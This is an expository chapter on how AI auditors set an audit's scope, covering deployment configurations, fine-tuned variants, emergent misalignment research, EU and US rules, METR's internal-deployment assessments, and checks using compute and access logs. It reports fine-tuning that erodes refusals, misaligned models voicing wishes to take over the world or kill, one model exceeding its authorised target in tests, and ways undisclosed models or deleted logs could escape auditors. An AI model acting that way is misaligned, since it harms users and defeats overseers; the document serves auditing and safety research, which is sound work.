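Customers may not know that a safeguard exists. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research and dropped the policy after complaints. An outside tester who got poor results on research tasks while the limits were in place could easily have attributed them to the model's weights.

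A safeguard may cover only some users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported an 11-month gap in these filters on an access route that contractors used. Testing only the public product would have missed the gap, so an auditor who concludes that filters are on should name the access routes they checked.

### Three ways to set the boundary

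Suppose the chain has 40 job-specific prompts, three sets of regional hiring notes, and two versions of the filter that removes applicants' names. That makes 40 × 3 × 2 = 240 configurations. The auditor could examine one specific configuration, examine a sample, or build a worst case.

Testing one exact configuration gives the most definite answer. The auditor might choose the one that handles the most applications and find that women passed at 85% of men's rate. Nobody has to extrapolate from a different setup, and another auditor could repeat the test if someone saved the configuration's components. But the finding doesn't cover the other 239 configurations, and it may stop applying the next time somebody edits the prompt. A client that picks the configuration can pick one likely to produce a good result, so the auditor should choose after seeing the full list and how much each configuration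 is used.

A sample supports a broader conclusion about the configurations in use during the audit. The auditor should sample complete configurations, because the Astra results show that the effect of one setting can depend on another. Even a fair sample can miss rare problems. If 12 of the 240 configurations fail the chain's criterion, a random sample of 30 has about a 19% chance of including none of them. If only one fails, the sample has an 87.5% chance of missing it. The auditor can reduce the harm from such misses by giving heavily used configurations a better chance of selection, but will then learn less about the rarely used ones. The list of configurations must also be complete, because a sample of any size will miss a separate route for contractors if nobody tells the auditor about it.

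To test the worst case, the auditor gives the model the strongest available scaffold and tools and switches the safeguards off. This setup suits questions about dangerous capabilities, because a model that can't plan a cyberattack under those conditions probably can't do so in an ordinary chat app with filters.

What counts as "strongest available" changes quickly, however. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and checks the program against what happens. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33% on the public games. With the same weights, it scored 95.35% in the new scaffold, which included a second attempt at games where it had done badly. An auditor who had treated the earlier score as a ceiling would have underestimated the score the model could reach by 82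 percentage points.

A bad worst-case result is also hard to interpret. In one test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The 48% is a good reason to want safeguards, but a customer can't infer from it how often Sol misbehaves with them on.

For fairness, there may be no worst case to test. Scaffolds have no fixed order from fair to unfair, since the same one made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so. Switching safeguards off can also hide unfairness. If the chain's filter wrongly blocked applications that mention medical work, it would reject many nurses, most of whom are women, and a test without the filter would miss this.

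All three choices have problems when a user adds a tool the auditor never saw. Suppose a recruiter connects a web search that looks up each applicant. The filter still removes names from the application, but the search returns a profile with a name and a photograph, which reveal the applicant's sex to the model. If the audit covered an exact configuration, readers can tell that it no longer applies, provided the report listed the tools and somebody compares the list with the current system. If the audit covered a sample, the auditor drew it from a list that did not include the new configuration, so the sample gives no estimate for it. An audit of the worst case is the most likely to create false confidence, because readers may think it covers every possible tool when it covers only tools no more powerful than the ones tested.

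Auditors can sample configurations using the same arithmetic that accountants routinely use to sample invoices, so much of ordinary scoping carries over. But every invoice for the year exists by the time the auditor draws the sample, whereas a recruiter can create a new configuration in a minute, even after the report is out. The auditor therefore has to define the boundary by a rule as well as by a list. For example, the rule could limit the conclusion to configurations in which the model's only tool is the lookup in the register of professional licences.

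For the chain, the auditor should test the most-used configuration thoroughly, sample the rest, and treat any new tool as outside the audit. The chain should also lock the list of tools so that recruiters can't add to it. For a provider worried about cyberattacks, the auditor should test a worst case to learn what the model can do, and then test the exact production setup to learn whether the safeguards contain those capabilities. The report should present the two results separately.

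### A configuration record

Whichever choice they make, the auditor and the client need a written description of what the auditor tested, with more detail than the model's name. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* makes this argument for research papers, because a scaffold also determines how an agent handles errors, shortens long conversations and stops a task. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, proposes that providers attach the model version to every response, since they can change filters, infrastructure and default settings without changing the identifier that software uses to request the model.

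The auditor should keep dated copies of supporting documents rather than rely on links, because linked pages can change. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a Fortune reporter compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found five altered metrics. The hallucination rate given in the post went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%.

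The proposed record below draws on these cases and includes example entries for the retail chain. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone edits the file.

| Field | What the auditor should require | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Identifier requested; version reported in the response, if any | Small 3; provider reports no version |
| Access route | App or API, account type, region | API, business account, EU servers |
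| Client's prompts | Full text and fingerprint of each | 40 job prompts, kept in a confidential annex |
| Provider's prompt | Full text, or a statement that the provider withheld it | Not disclosed |
| Model settings | Randomness, reasoning effort, maximum length, and any defaults left in place | Reasoning effort low; randomness at default, value unknown |
| Scaffold | Software version, step limit, retries, and what it keeps or discards between steps | Version 7.2; one retry; keeps nothing between applications |
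| Tools | Name, version and permissions of each; who can add more | Licence register, read-only; only the IT department can add tools |
| Retrieved data | Sources and a dated copy of what the model could see | Three sets of regional hiring notes, copied on 1 March |
| Safeguards | Version and threshold of each filter; routes where it is off; what happens after a block | Name filter, two versions, on for all applications; provider's filters not disclosed |
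| Routing | Any other model that may answer, and when | Provider won't confirm |
| Decision rule | How the system turns the output into an action | Recruiters read applications that score 60 or more |
| Time in use | Start and end of each configuration, with a log of edits | From 09:00 on 1 March; next prompt edit on 4 April |
| Test differences | Every way in which the tested setup departed from normal use | Auditor's applications were invented; everything else identical |
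| Boundary | Which fields may vary without leaving the audit, and within what limits | Any listed prompt or notes; no new tools |

The chain can fill in most of these fields itself but needs the provider to supply the hidden prompt and details of the provider's filters and routing. The auditor should accept "not disclosed" as an entry but never a blank, because a blank under safeguards could mean that no filter exists, that the provider refused to answer, or that nobody asked.

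## Deciding which fine-tuned variants the audit covers

The retail chain might decide that Small 3, the cheap model it rents, needs more training on retail jobs. It sends the provider 20,000 old applications with its recruiters' decisions, and the provider trains Small 3 further on them. The chain now screens applicants with its own variant. If its recruiters used to favour men, the variant may favour men too, and an audit of the standard Small 3 would not reveal it.

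Engineers call this further training "fine-tuning." They can adjust all of a model's weights, or use fewer computing resources with a method such as LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

One audited model can lead to many variants in several ways. With a fine-tuning service, customers supply examples, and the provider trains the variant and usually keeps the weights. When a developer publishes weights for download, anyone can train a copy and post the result without telling the developer. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank distillation as the deepest form of customisation, followed by fine-tuning, and a change of prompt as the shallowest.

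Developers can also alter a model's weights without further training. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) mentions pruning, which removes parts of the network, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. An auditor should list pruned and quantised copies alongside the fine-tuned variants, since both methods can change the model's behaviour.

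### Evidence that safety findings don't carry over

In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers in that period found the effect even with small amounts of training data, with harmless data and with LoRA.

Later experiments measure how much fine-tuning weakens safety, usually by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that the average rate across five model families rose from 32.21% to 39.91% after fine-tuning for ordinary tasks. In *NeST* (2026), the average was 53.8% for ten fine-tuned models, compared with 44.5% for the models they came from. Both papers propose ways to repair the damage, which gives the researchers some reason to choose cases that need repair, but the two increases are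 similar. A customer who checked only task performance could easily miss such an increase, since the fine-tuned models in *SafeGene* scored 90.06% on their new tasks.

These averages depend heavily on how researchers measure safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models sometimes answered safety questions incoherently, and that automated judges were unreliable on those answers. The apparent effect of fine-tuning could change with the choice of benchmark or judge. An auditor who compares a variant with its parent should therefore use the same questions and the same judge for both, and read a sample of the answers.

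### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws and another on secure code. Only the first copy then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that it wished to take over the world and was willing to kill people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because nothing in the training data expressed such views.

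Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known figure from that work, a 20% misalignment rate, comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another AI model scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. For a sentence that began with a betrayal of trust, the secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code copy wrote about making the person beg for their life at gunpoint. The researchers trained every pair twice with different random seeds, which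 set the chance elements of training.

The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both runs. Each has more than 200 billion weights. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap between the two copies was 3.06 points in one run and 4.42 in the other. Three more models showed the effect in only one run.

Other results don't support leaving variants of smaller models out of the audit. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work by Chua and colleagues in which training on insecure code had no effect on Qwen3-32B, but medical training led to a rate of about 42%. The subject of the training data seems to matter at least as much as the model's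 size.

Small details of the data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in the length of the answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned.

Emergent misalignment is therefore real but erratic, and three of Schreiber and Goldstein's findings complicate audits. First, Llama-3.1-70B showed a significant effect with one seed but not with the other, so two variants with the same parent and the same training data can get different results. Second, DeepSeek-V3.1 was still safe at step 8 of 40, when it had learned at least 93% of the task, so an auditor needs to know which checkpoint the customer uses. Third, models that were better aligned at the start tended to lose more alignment (a correlation of −0.60).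 That may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning, but it is a reason not to treat a parent's excellent result as reassurance about its variants.

A variant that passes ordinary tests may still be misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three mitigations that developers use in production. The mitigations reduced the misaligned behaviour but also made what remained depend on particular triggers, some of them harmless prompts.

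Researchers know less about distillation. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a finding that misalignment can pass from a teacher model to its student. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) examines whether a student can also acquire safety that its teacher learned early in training and keep it through later fine-tuning, but describes its results as "not a guarantee of deployment safety". Until there is stronger evidence, an auditor should treat a distilled model as a separate model.

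### Who answers for a variant in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. It does not specify when someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the current answer.

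In the July 2025 text, the European Commission considers a downstream modifier to be the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for models with systemic risk, the most capable class, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

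A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the heavier duties that apply to such models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the original provider's own fine-tuning never creates a new model under the guidelines, however much computing power it uses. When a customer fine-tunes through a provider's service, the guidelines don't settle which of them is the modifier, though control of the weights may be an important factor. The retail chain's provider keeps the weights of the chain's variant, so it may still be responsible for that variant as part of Small 3. The chain's duties for its screening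 system come from the rules on high-risk systems, which have their own test of "substantial modification".

The European Commission has been able to enforce providers' duties, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Its *General FAQ* repeats the one-third rule but adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The AI Office, the Commission's body for these rules, has issued a separate FAQ. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, that FAQ explains how responsibility can shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control over the resulting system.

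### Why computing power is a poor measure of change

The emergent misalignment experiments fall far below the EU threshold, which is one third of the original model's training compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text. A variant has about as many weights as its parent, so we can compare the amounts of text alone. If the parent learned from 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, and each of the 5,400 insecure-code examples was 500 tokens long, the fine-tuning used 2.7 million tokens, or 0.000027% of the original amount. A modifier would need more than a million times as much text to reach the threshold.

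The measure can also overstate a change, because a company could use a great deal of computing power to train on text much like the original training data and change the model's behaviour very little. Pruning and quantisation can change behaviour with no further training.

*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by compliance practitioners, makes a similar objection and adds that modifiers may struggle to estimate the computing power involved. Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases a risk. They also want the developer to test the base model in general conditions and the customiser to test the adapted model in its intended use.

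An auditor should not use the Commission's legal threshold to decide whether a finding still holds for a variant. The threshold determines who has to do the paperwork, and compute is a reasonable measure for that purpose because a test based on behaviour could burden thousands of small companies that had made trivial changes. Even then, the guidelines treat compute only as an indicator of whether a change is significant, which is the underlying test.

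Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. Their preferred method is to score the original and modified models on several capabilities and add up the absolute differences. They concede that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. Emergent misalignment is one such change, so an audit of safety or fairness needs to test those properties too. Pacchiardi and colleagues also know of no way to set an upper limit in advance on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model, and they doubt one will appear soon. Without that limit, an auditor can't calculate whether a parent model's result still holds for its variants, and has to test them or leave them out.

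### Exclude the variants, audit the service or test a sample

Suppose the provider's fine-tuning service has produced 200 customer variants of Small 3, and the provider wants an audit of their safety.

The auditor could exclude all fine-tuned variants. This takes no extra work and is honest, provided the auditor states plainly in the conclusion that it covers Small 3 only as the provider supplies it. Exclusion suits a model with downloadable weights, because the developer can't list variants it doesn't know about. It is a poor choice for a fine-tuning service, because much of the use may be left out. If 70% of the requests for Small 3 go to customer variants, the audit covers only the other 30%. The auditor should therefore report the excluded share.

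An audit of the fine-tuning service would instead examine how the provider screens training data, limits the training, tests each finished variant and decides whether to release it. The auditor can test these controls by submitting trial jobs. The training data for one job should contain insecure code, because a filter that looks for violent or hateful text would let it through.

Some useful controls are easy to apply. Schreiber and Goldstein reduced GPT-4o's learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) to 0.03 times its usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. A provider could also repair each variant before release. The method in *NeST* reduced the average attack success rate of the ten fine-tuned models from 53.8% to 0.8%. The method in *SafeGene* achieved a much smaller reduction, from 39.91% to 28.44%.

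The main advantage of auditing the service is that the conclusion can cover variants that customers create later, as long as the controls stay in place. But that conclusion is about the controls, so an auditor may confirm that the provider tested every variant and still not know whether the tests would catch a problem that appears only with an unusual trigger. The service's controls also don't apply to downloaded copies.

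If a model can be downloaded, the auditor can fine-tune new variants instead of collecting existing ones. *Can Native Safety Travel?* fine-tunes models on unsafe examples to test whether they stay safe. An auditor could do the same with unsafe examples, insecure code and some ordinary customer data, and report how much of each it took to weaken the model's safeguards. The result would not cover the copies already in circulation, but it would show a buyer how easily fine-tuning can remove the safeguards.

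Testing a sample gives the most direct evidence about variants that already exist. For the provider's 200 variants, the best plan is to audit the service and also test a sample, because failures in the sample would reveal weaknesses in the controls. The chain's own auditor can just test the chain's one variant.

### How much a sample can rule out

The auditor draws 50 of the 200 variants at random, and none fails. Some of the other 150 may still be faulty. To estimate how many, the auditor calculates how likely a clean sample would be for each possible number of faulty variants.

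If 10 of the 200 variants are faulty, the chance that the first of them is outside the sample is 150/200. Given that, the chance for the second is 149/199, and so on down to 141/191 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 5.2% chance of a clean sample. With 11 faulty variants, the chance falls to 3.8%. At 95% confidence, the auditor rules out any number of faulty variants that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore rule out 11 or more, but must conclude that up to 10 of the 200 variants, or 5%, may be faulty.

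A stronger conclusion requires a much larger sample. The auditor would have to test 155 variants to rule out two or more faulty ones, and 191 to rule out any. The calculation also assumes that the tests never miss a fault. If they catch only 80% of faulty variants, there could still be up to about 13 faulty variants after a sample of 50 shows no faults.

### Why sampling by risk may be better

Random sampling treats all 200 variants alike, although the auditor usually knows something about them. A variant that a hospital trained on medical advice deserves more attention than one that a hotel trained on its menus. Other reasons for concern include training on security code or risky financial advice, a high learning rate, training that continued long after the model had learned its task, and missing documentation.

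Suppose 40 of the 200 variants look risky for such reasons, and 10 of the 200 are faulty, including 8 of those 40. An auditor who can test 50 variants could draw all 50 at random, or test all 40 that look risky and draw 10 from the other 160.

| | 50 at random from all 200 | All 40 risky ones and 10 at random from the other 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty variants the auditor can expect to find | 2.5 | 8.1 |
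| Chance of finding none | 5.2% | 0% |
| Faulty variants still possible, at 95% confidence, if none fails | 10 of the 200 | 40 of the other 160 |

Sampling by risk finds over three times as many faulty variants, which the provider can then fix or withdraw. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that 10 tests with no failures are weak evidence about 160 variants, a quarter of which could still be faulty. Auditors should therefore sample by risk if they want to find problems, but they need more random tests to estimate the share of faulty variants.

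The advantage also depends on guessing well where the faults are. The evidence on emergent misalignment is too inconsistent for a firm ranking, so the auditor should always draw part of the sample at random. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) is a useful precedent for the part chosen deliberately. It tests Hugging Face variants that cover different tasks and training methods, with and without safety notes, including some that their makers intended to be unsafe. It acknowledges that the selection is biased towards publicly documented variants, so its failure rate can't be generalised to all the variants on the site.

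A quick comparison of each variant with its parent could improve the ranking. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe CAPA, which measures how far two models agree beyond chance. In its simplest form, it is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If a parent and a variant each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their score is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The auditor could score all 200 variants this way and add those with the lowest scores to the risky group. The questions have to concern the audit's criteria, because a variant can agree with its parent about geography and still have become more willing to help with burglary.

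Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. An auditor with access to the parent model's internal activity could use this to help pick the questions that variants are most likely to fail.

The auditor should keep the sample secret until testing starts. Otherwise the provider could fix the 50 sampled variants and leave the other 150 unchanged.

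## Covering models used only inside the company

The provider's staff run Flagship 4, an unreleased checkpoint, as a research agent with access to training code. The retail chain will never send Flagship 4 an application, but the agent could change how Small 3 scores the chain's applicants by editing the code that trains Small 3.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without a public release. An auditor who waits for product releases can easily miss it. An internal model may have no launch date, product name or published documents to start from, because staff can begin using it a few at a time while training continues, and the company may replace it without ever announcing it. Customers and regulators can't request an audit of a model if they don't know it exists. Even if the company later releases the model, the staff version may have had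 fewer filters, or permission to run commands on the company's own servers, so an audit of the public product may not cover the version staff used.

Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, available inside the company for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. An auditor who started work on the day of the announcement would have missed those weeks of use.

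Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to write a risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. These reports would arrive when the risk begins. But the company decides whether a new model is "substantially" more capable, and outsiders can't see that it has done so. METR avoided this problem by choosing dates in advance.

### Four companies and one month

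For its *Frontier Risk Report* on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR set a fixed window of 16 February to 16 March 2026. It studied the internal models and information that the companies shared, then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public details METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report without the others.

The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval. The report came out on 19 May, 64 days after the window closed.

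The fixed window let METR examine models that had no launch date and cover all four companies over the same month. No company could delay its assessment until a safer model was ready. The window also allowed a broader conclusion about rogue deployments, without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits this to the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access. For risks from misalignment, METR considers periodic assessment of a company much more promising than assessment of a single model at its public release.

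Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, but the model was available internally by late February, within METR's window. An audit triggered by the announcement would have begun after the window had closed. METR's executive summary doesn't name the models the companies shared, however, so readers can't tell whether Mythos Preview was one of them.

The window did not cover anything that staff began using after 16 March. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its conclusion was already becoming outdated when it was published. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

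Because companies could leave silently, readers can't tell whether a fifth one took part, disliked its private report and withdrew. The four named companies may therefore be a favourable selection, and METR's conclusion is weak evidence about any other developer.

METR describes the models it received as each company's "most capable internal model(s)". That description depends on the companies' confirmation, because METR could compare those models with public ones but could not test a model that nobody had mentioned. "Most capable" is also ambiguous, because one model may be best at mathematics and another at breaking into computers. And a weaker model that can edit training code may be more dangerous than a stronger one that only answers questions. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that reports can generally focus on the "most capable or highest risk" internal model, which is a better rule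 for an audit too.

An auditor who has to rely on the company's word about its internal models should get a written statement specific enough that one log entry could disprove it. For example, a manager could sign a statement that, between two given dates, no member of staff had access to a model that scored higher than Flagship 4 on three named tests, and that no model other than Flagship 4 had permission to change training code.

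### The November assessment and its redactions

METR's next exercise covered only Anthropic, in greater depth. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October 2026 METR spent time with Anthropic's researchers and saw training metrics from inside the company, as well as benchmark results for models it had not released. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to run the unreleased models itself. METR was auditing the pace of Anthropic's research, and the internal models were part of the evidence.

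Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help with the research accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

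The unreleased models affected this result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could support a different account, in which progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule that account out. Brinsa reports more cautiously that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Even on the cautious reading, an auditor who left these models out of scope could have reached a materially different conclusion about the company.

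Readers can check little of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended significantly on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but METR says they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

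On the same day, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered February to July. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that its research had sped up significantly because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR had read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

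The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its 15 July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers learned of that possibility on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

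A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic for the complete METR report. Anthropic refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). The company accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that it continues to assess. The committee's chair replied the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026) and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons for keeping material from the public don't prevent a company from showing it to a parliamentary committee.

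Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic says it worries that competitors would learn how to go faster, but sharing a confidential copy with a few readers carries far less of that risk than publishing the report. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, where the public gets a summary or a redacted version while the board, executives and sometimes regulators get the full report. A second reader could at least check whether METR's conclusions follow from its evidence. A parliamentary committee may lack the expertise to do that alone, and every extra copy makes a leak more likely, so a technical regulator might be a better choice.

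Redaction can also narrow an assessment before anyone writes a report. *Total research transparency would be nice* criticizes the requirement that evaluators justify in advance why each piece of information they want to publish bears closely on misalignment. An auditor may want to publish that a company has five internal models instead of two, without yet knowing whether the number matters. The contract should therefore list facts that the auditor can always publish, such as the number of internal models, the dates staff first used them, and how many the auditor examined.

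### What the law requires

According to Maheshwari and colleagues, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice all require developers of frontier models to plan how they will manage the risks of internal use, and to report on their safeguards and the risks that remain. The three differ mainly in timing and in who can read the reports.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they govern internal use of frontier models and secure unreleased weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Developers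 can submit the summaries confidentially, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The summaries about internal use go only to the state, but an auditor can ask the developer for copies and compare them with the list of models. If the summary for the second quarter mentions a model that isn't on the list, the auditor has found a gap with very little effort.

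New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, and a new state office will have the power to write detailed rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the legislature amended the Act to bring it closer to California's law. The final version keeps a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

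Developers of the most capable models can sign the voluntary EU Code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code requires the most detail about versions. Signatories must report to the AI Office on the versions of a model that they use internally as well as those on the market, and describe how their risks and safeguards differ. But a signatory normally prepares this report before it puts a model on the market, so a model that never reaches the market may appear only in a report about one that does.

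None of the three states gives the public a list of internal models, and regulators in California and New York must largely trust the developer's summary. Illinois will require outside auditors from 2028, and they will need some way to tell whether a developer's summaries of internal risks leave out a model.

### Testing whether the list is complete

An AI auditor who tests only the models on the provider's list can confirm that those models exist, but not that the list is complete. Similarly, an accountant can confirm that the machines in a company's ledger exist by looking for each one on the factory floor, but has to start from the machines on the floor and look each one up in the ledger to confirm that none is missing. To check that the list of models is complete, the AI auditor needs evidence that the company created for some other purpose, such as paying for computers or controlling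 staff access.

Computing records are the best place to look for large undisclosed training runs. Suppose the provider has 50,000 AI chips and the audit covers 90 days.

| Use of the provider's chips | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training runs on the list | 52 |
| Serving customers | 31 |
| Staff use of listed models | 11 |
| Repairs and idle time | 9 |
| Unexplained | 5 |
| Total available (50,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days) | 108 |

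If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the unexplained 5 million chip-hours amount to 5,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴, or 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would need about 69 million chip-hours on these chips. The provider therefore can't have trained a new frontier model from scratch with the unexplained chip-hours.

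The company could still have trained many variants. A fine-tuning run on 1,000 chips for five days takes 120,000 chip-hours, so up to 41 such runs would fit in the gap. Staff could also have connected a listed model to new tools or removed its filters without using any training time.

The auditor also has to check that the total is right. It can compare the number of chips with suppliers' invoices and electricity bills, and can ask cloud companies to confirm how much computing they rented to the provider, as accountants ask a bank to confirm a client's balance. But the auditor can write only to suppliers it knows about, and a company determined to hide a run could rent chips through a subsidiary.

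Access logs are better for finding variants and staff versions with extra permissions. Suppose staff sent requests to 34 identifiers during the 90 days, and the auditor can match 30 of them to listed models. Of the other four, two are old names for Flagship 3 and one belongs to an automatic test that runs no model. The last belongs to a version of Flagship 4 that had further training in computer security and is missing from the list. The logs may also record which tools each version could use and who had access to it.

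In its November assessment, METR used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees as its start date, which let it place released and unreleased models on one timeline. That date works for a model the whole company uses, but a model reserved for a team of 40 would never have one. An auditor concerned with risk should instead use the day someone outside the team that trained the model first used it, or the day the model first got permission to change company systems, whichever came first.

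Logs usually cover only requests that go through the company's normal software. A researcher who can access the model's weights may load them directly onto a machine without leaving an entry in those logs. The storage system may still record that someone copied a large file, so the auditor should compare the two sets of records. An administrator who can delete entries from both could defeat this check.

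A staff account gives an auditor another way to find internal models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Someone with this access can see which models the internal tools offer and can hear colleagues mention others. But ordinary employees don't see everything, and most of them may not have access to the most sensitive model.

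Interviews can reveal models that left no obvious record, but they easily miss models that few people know about. Suppose 20 of the provider's 400 researchers know about an unlisted model, and the auditor interviews 30 researchers at random. The chance that none of the 30 knows about it is 20%. If only five researchers know, the chance rises to 68%. The auditor can search more efficiently by interviewing people who work with many teams, such as those who allocate chips, grant permissions or approve spending.

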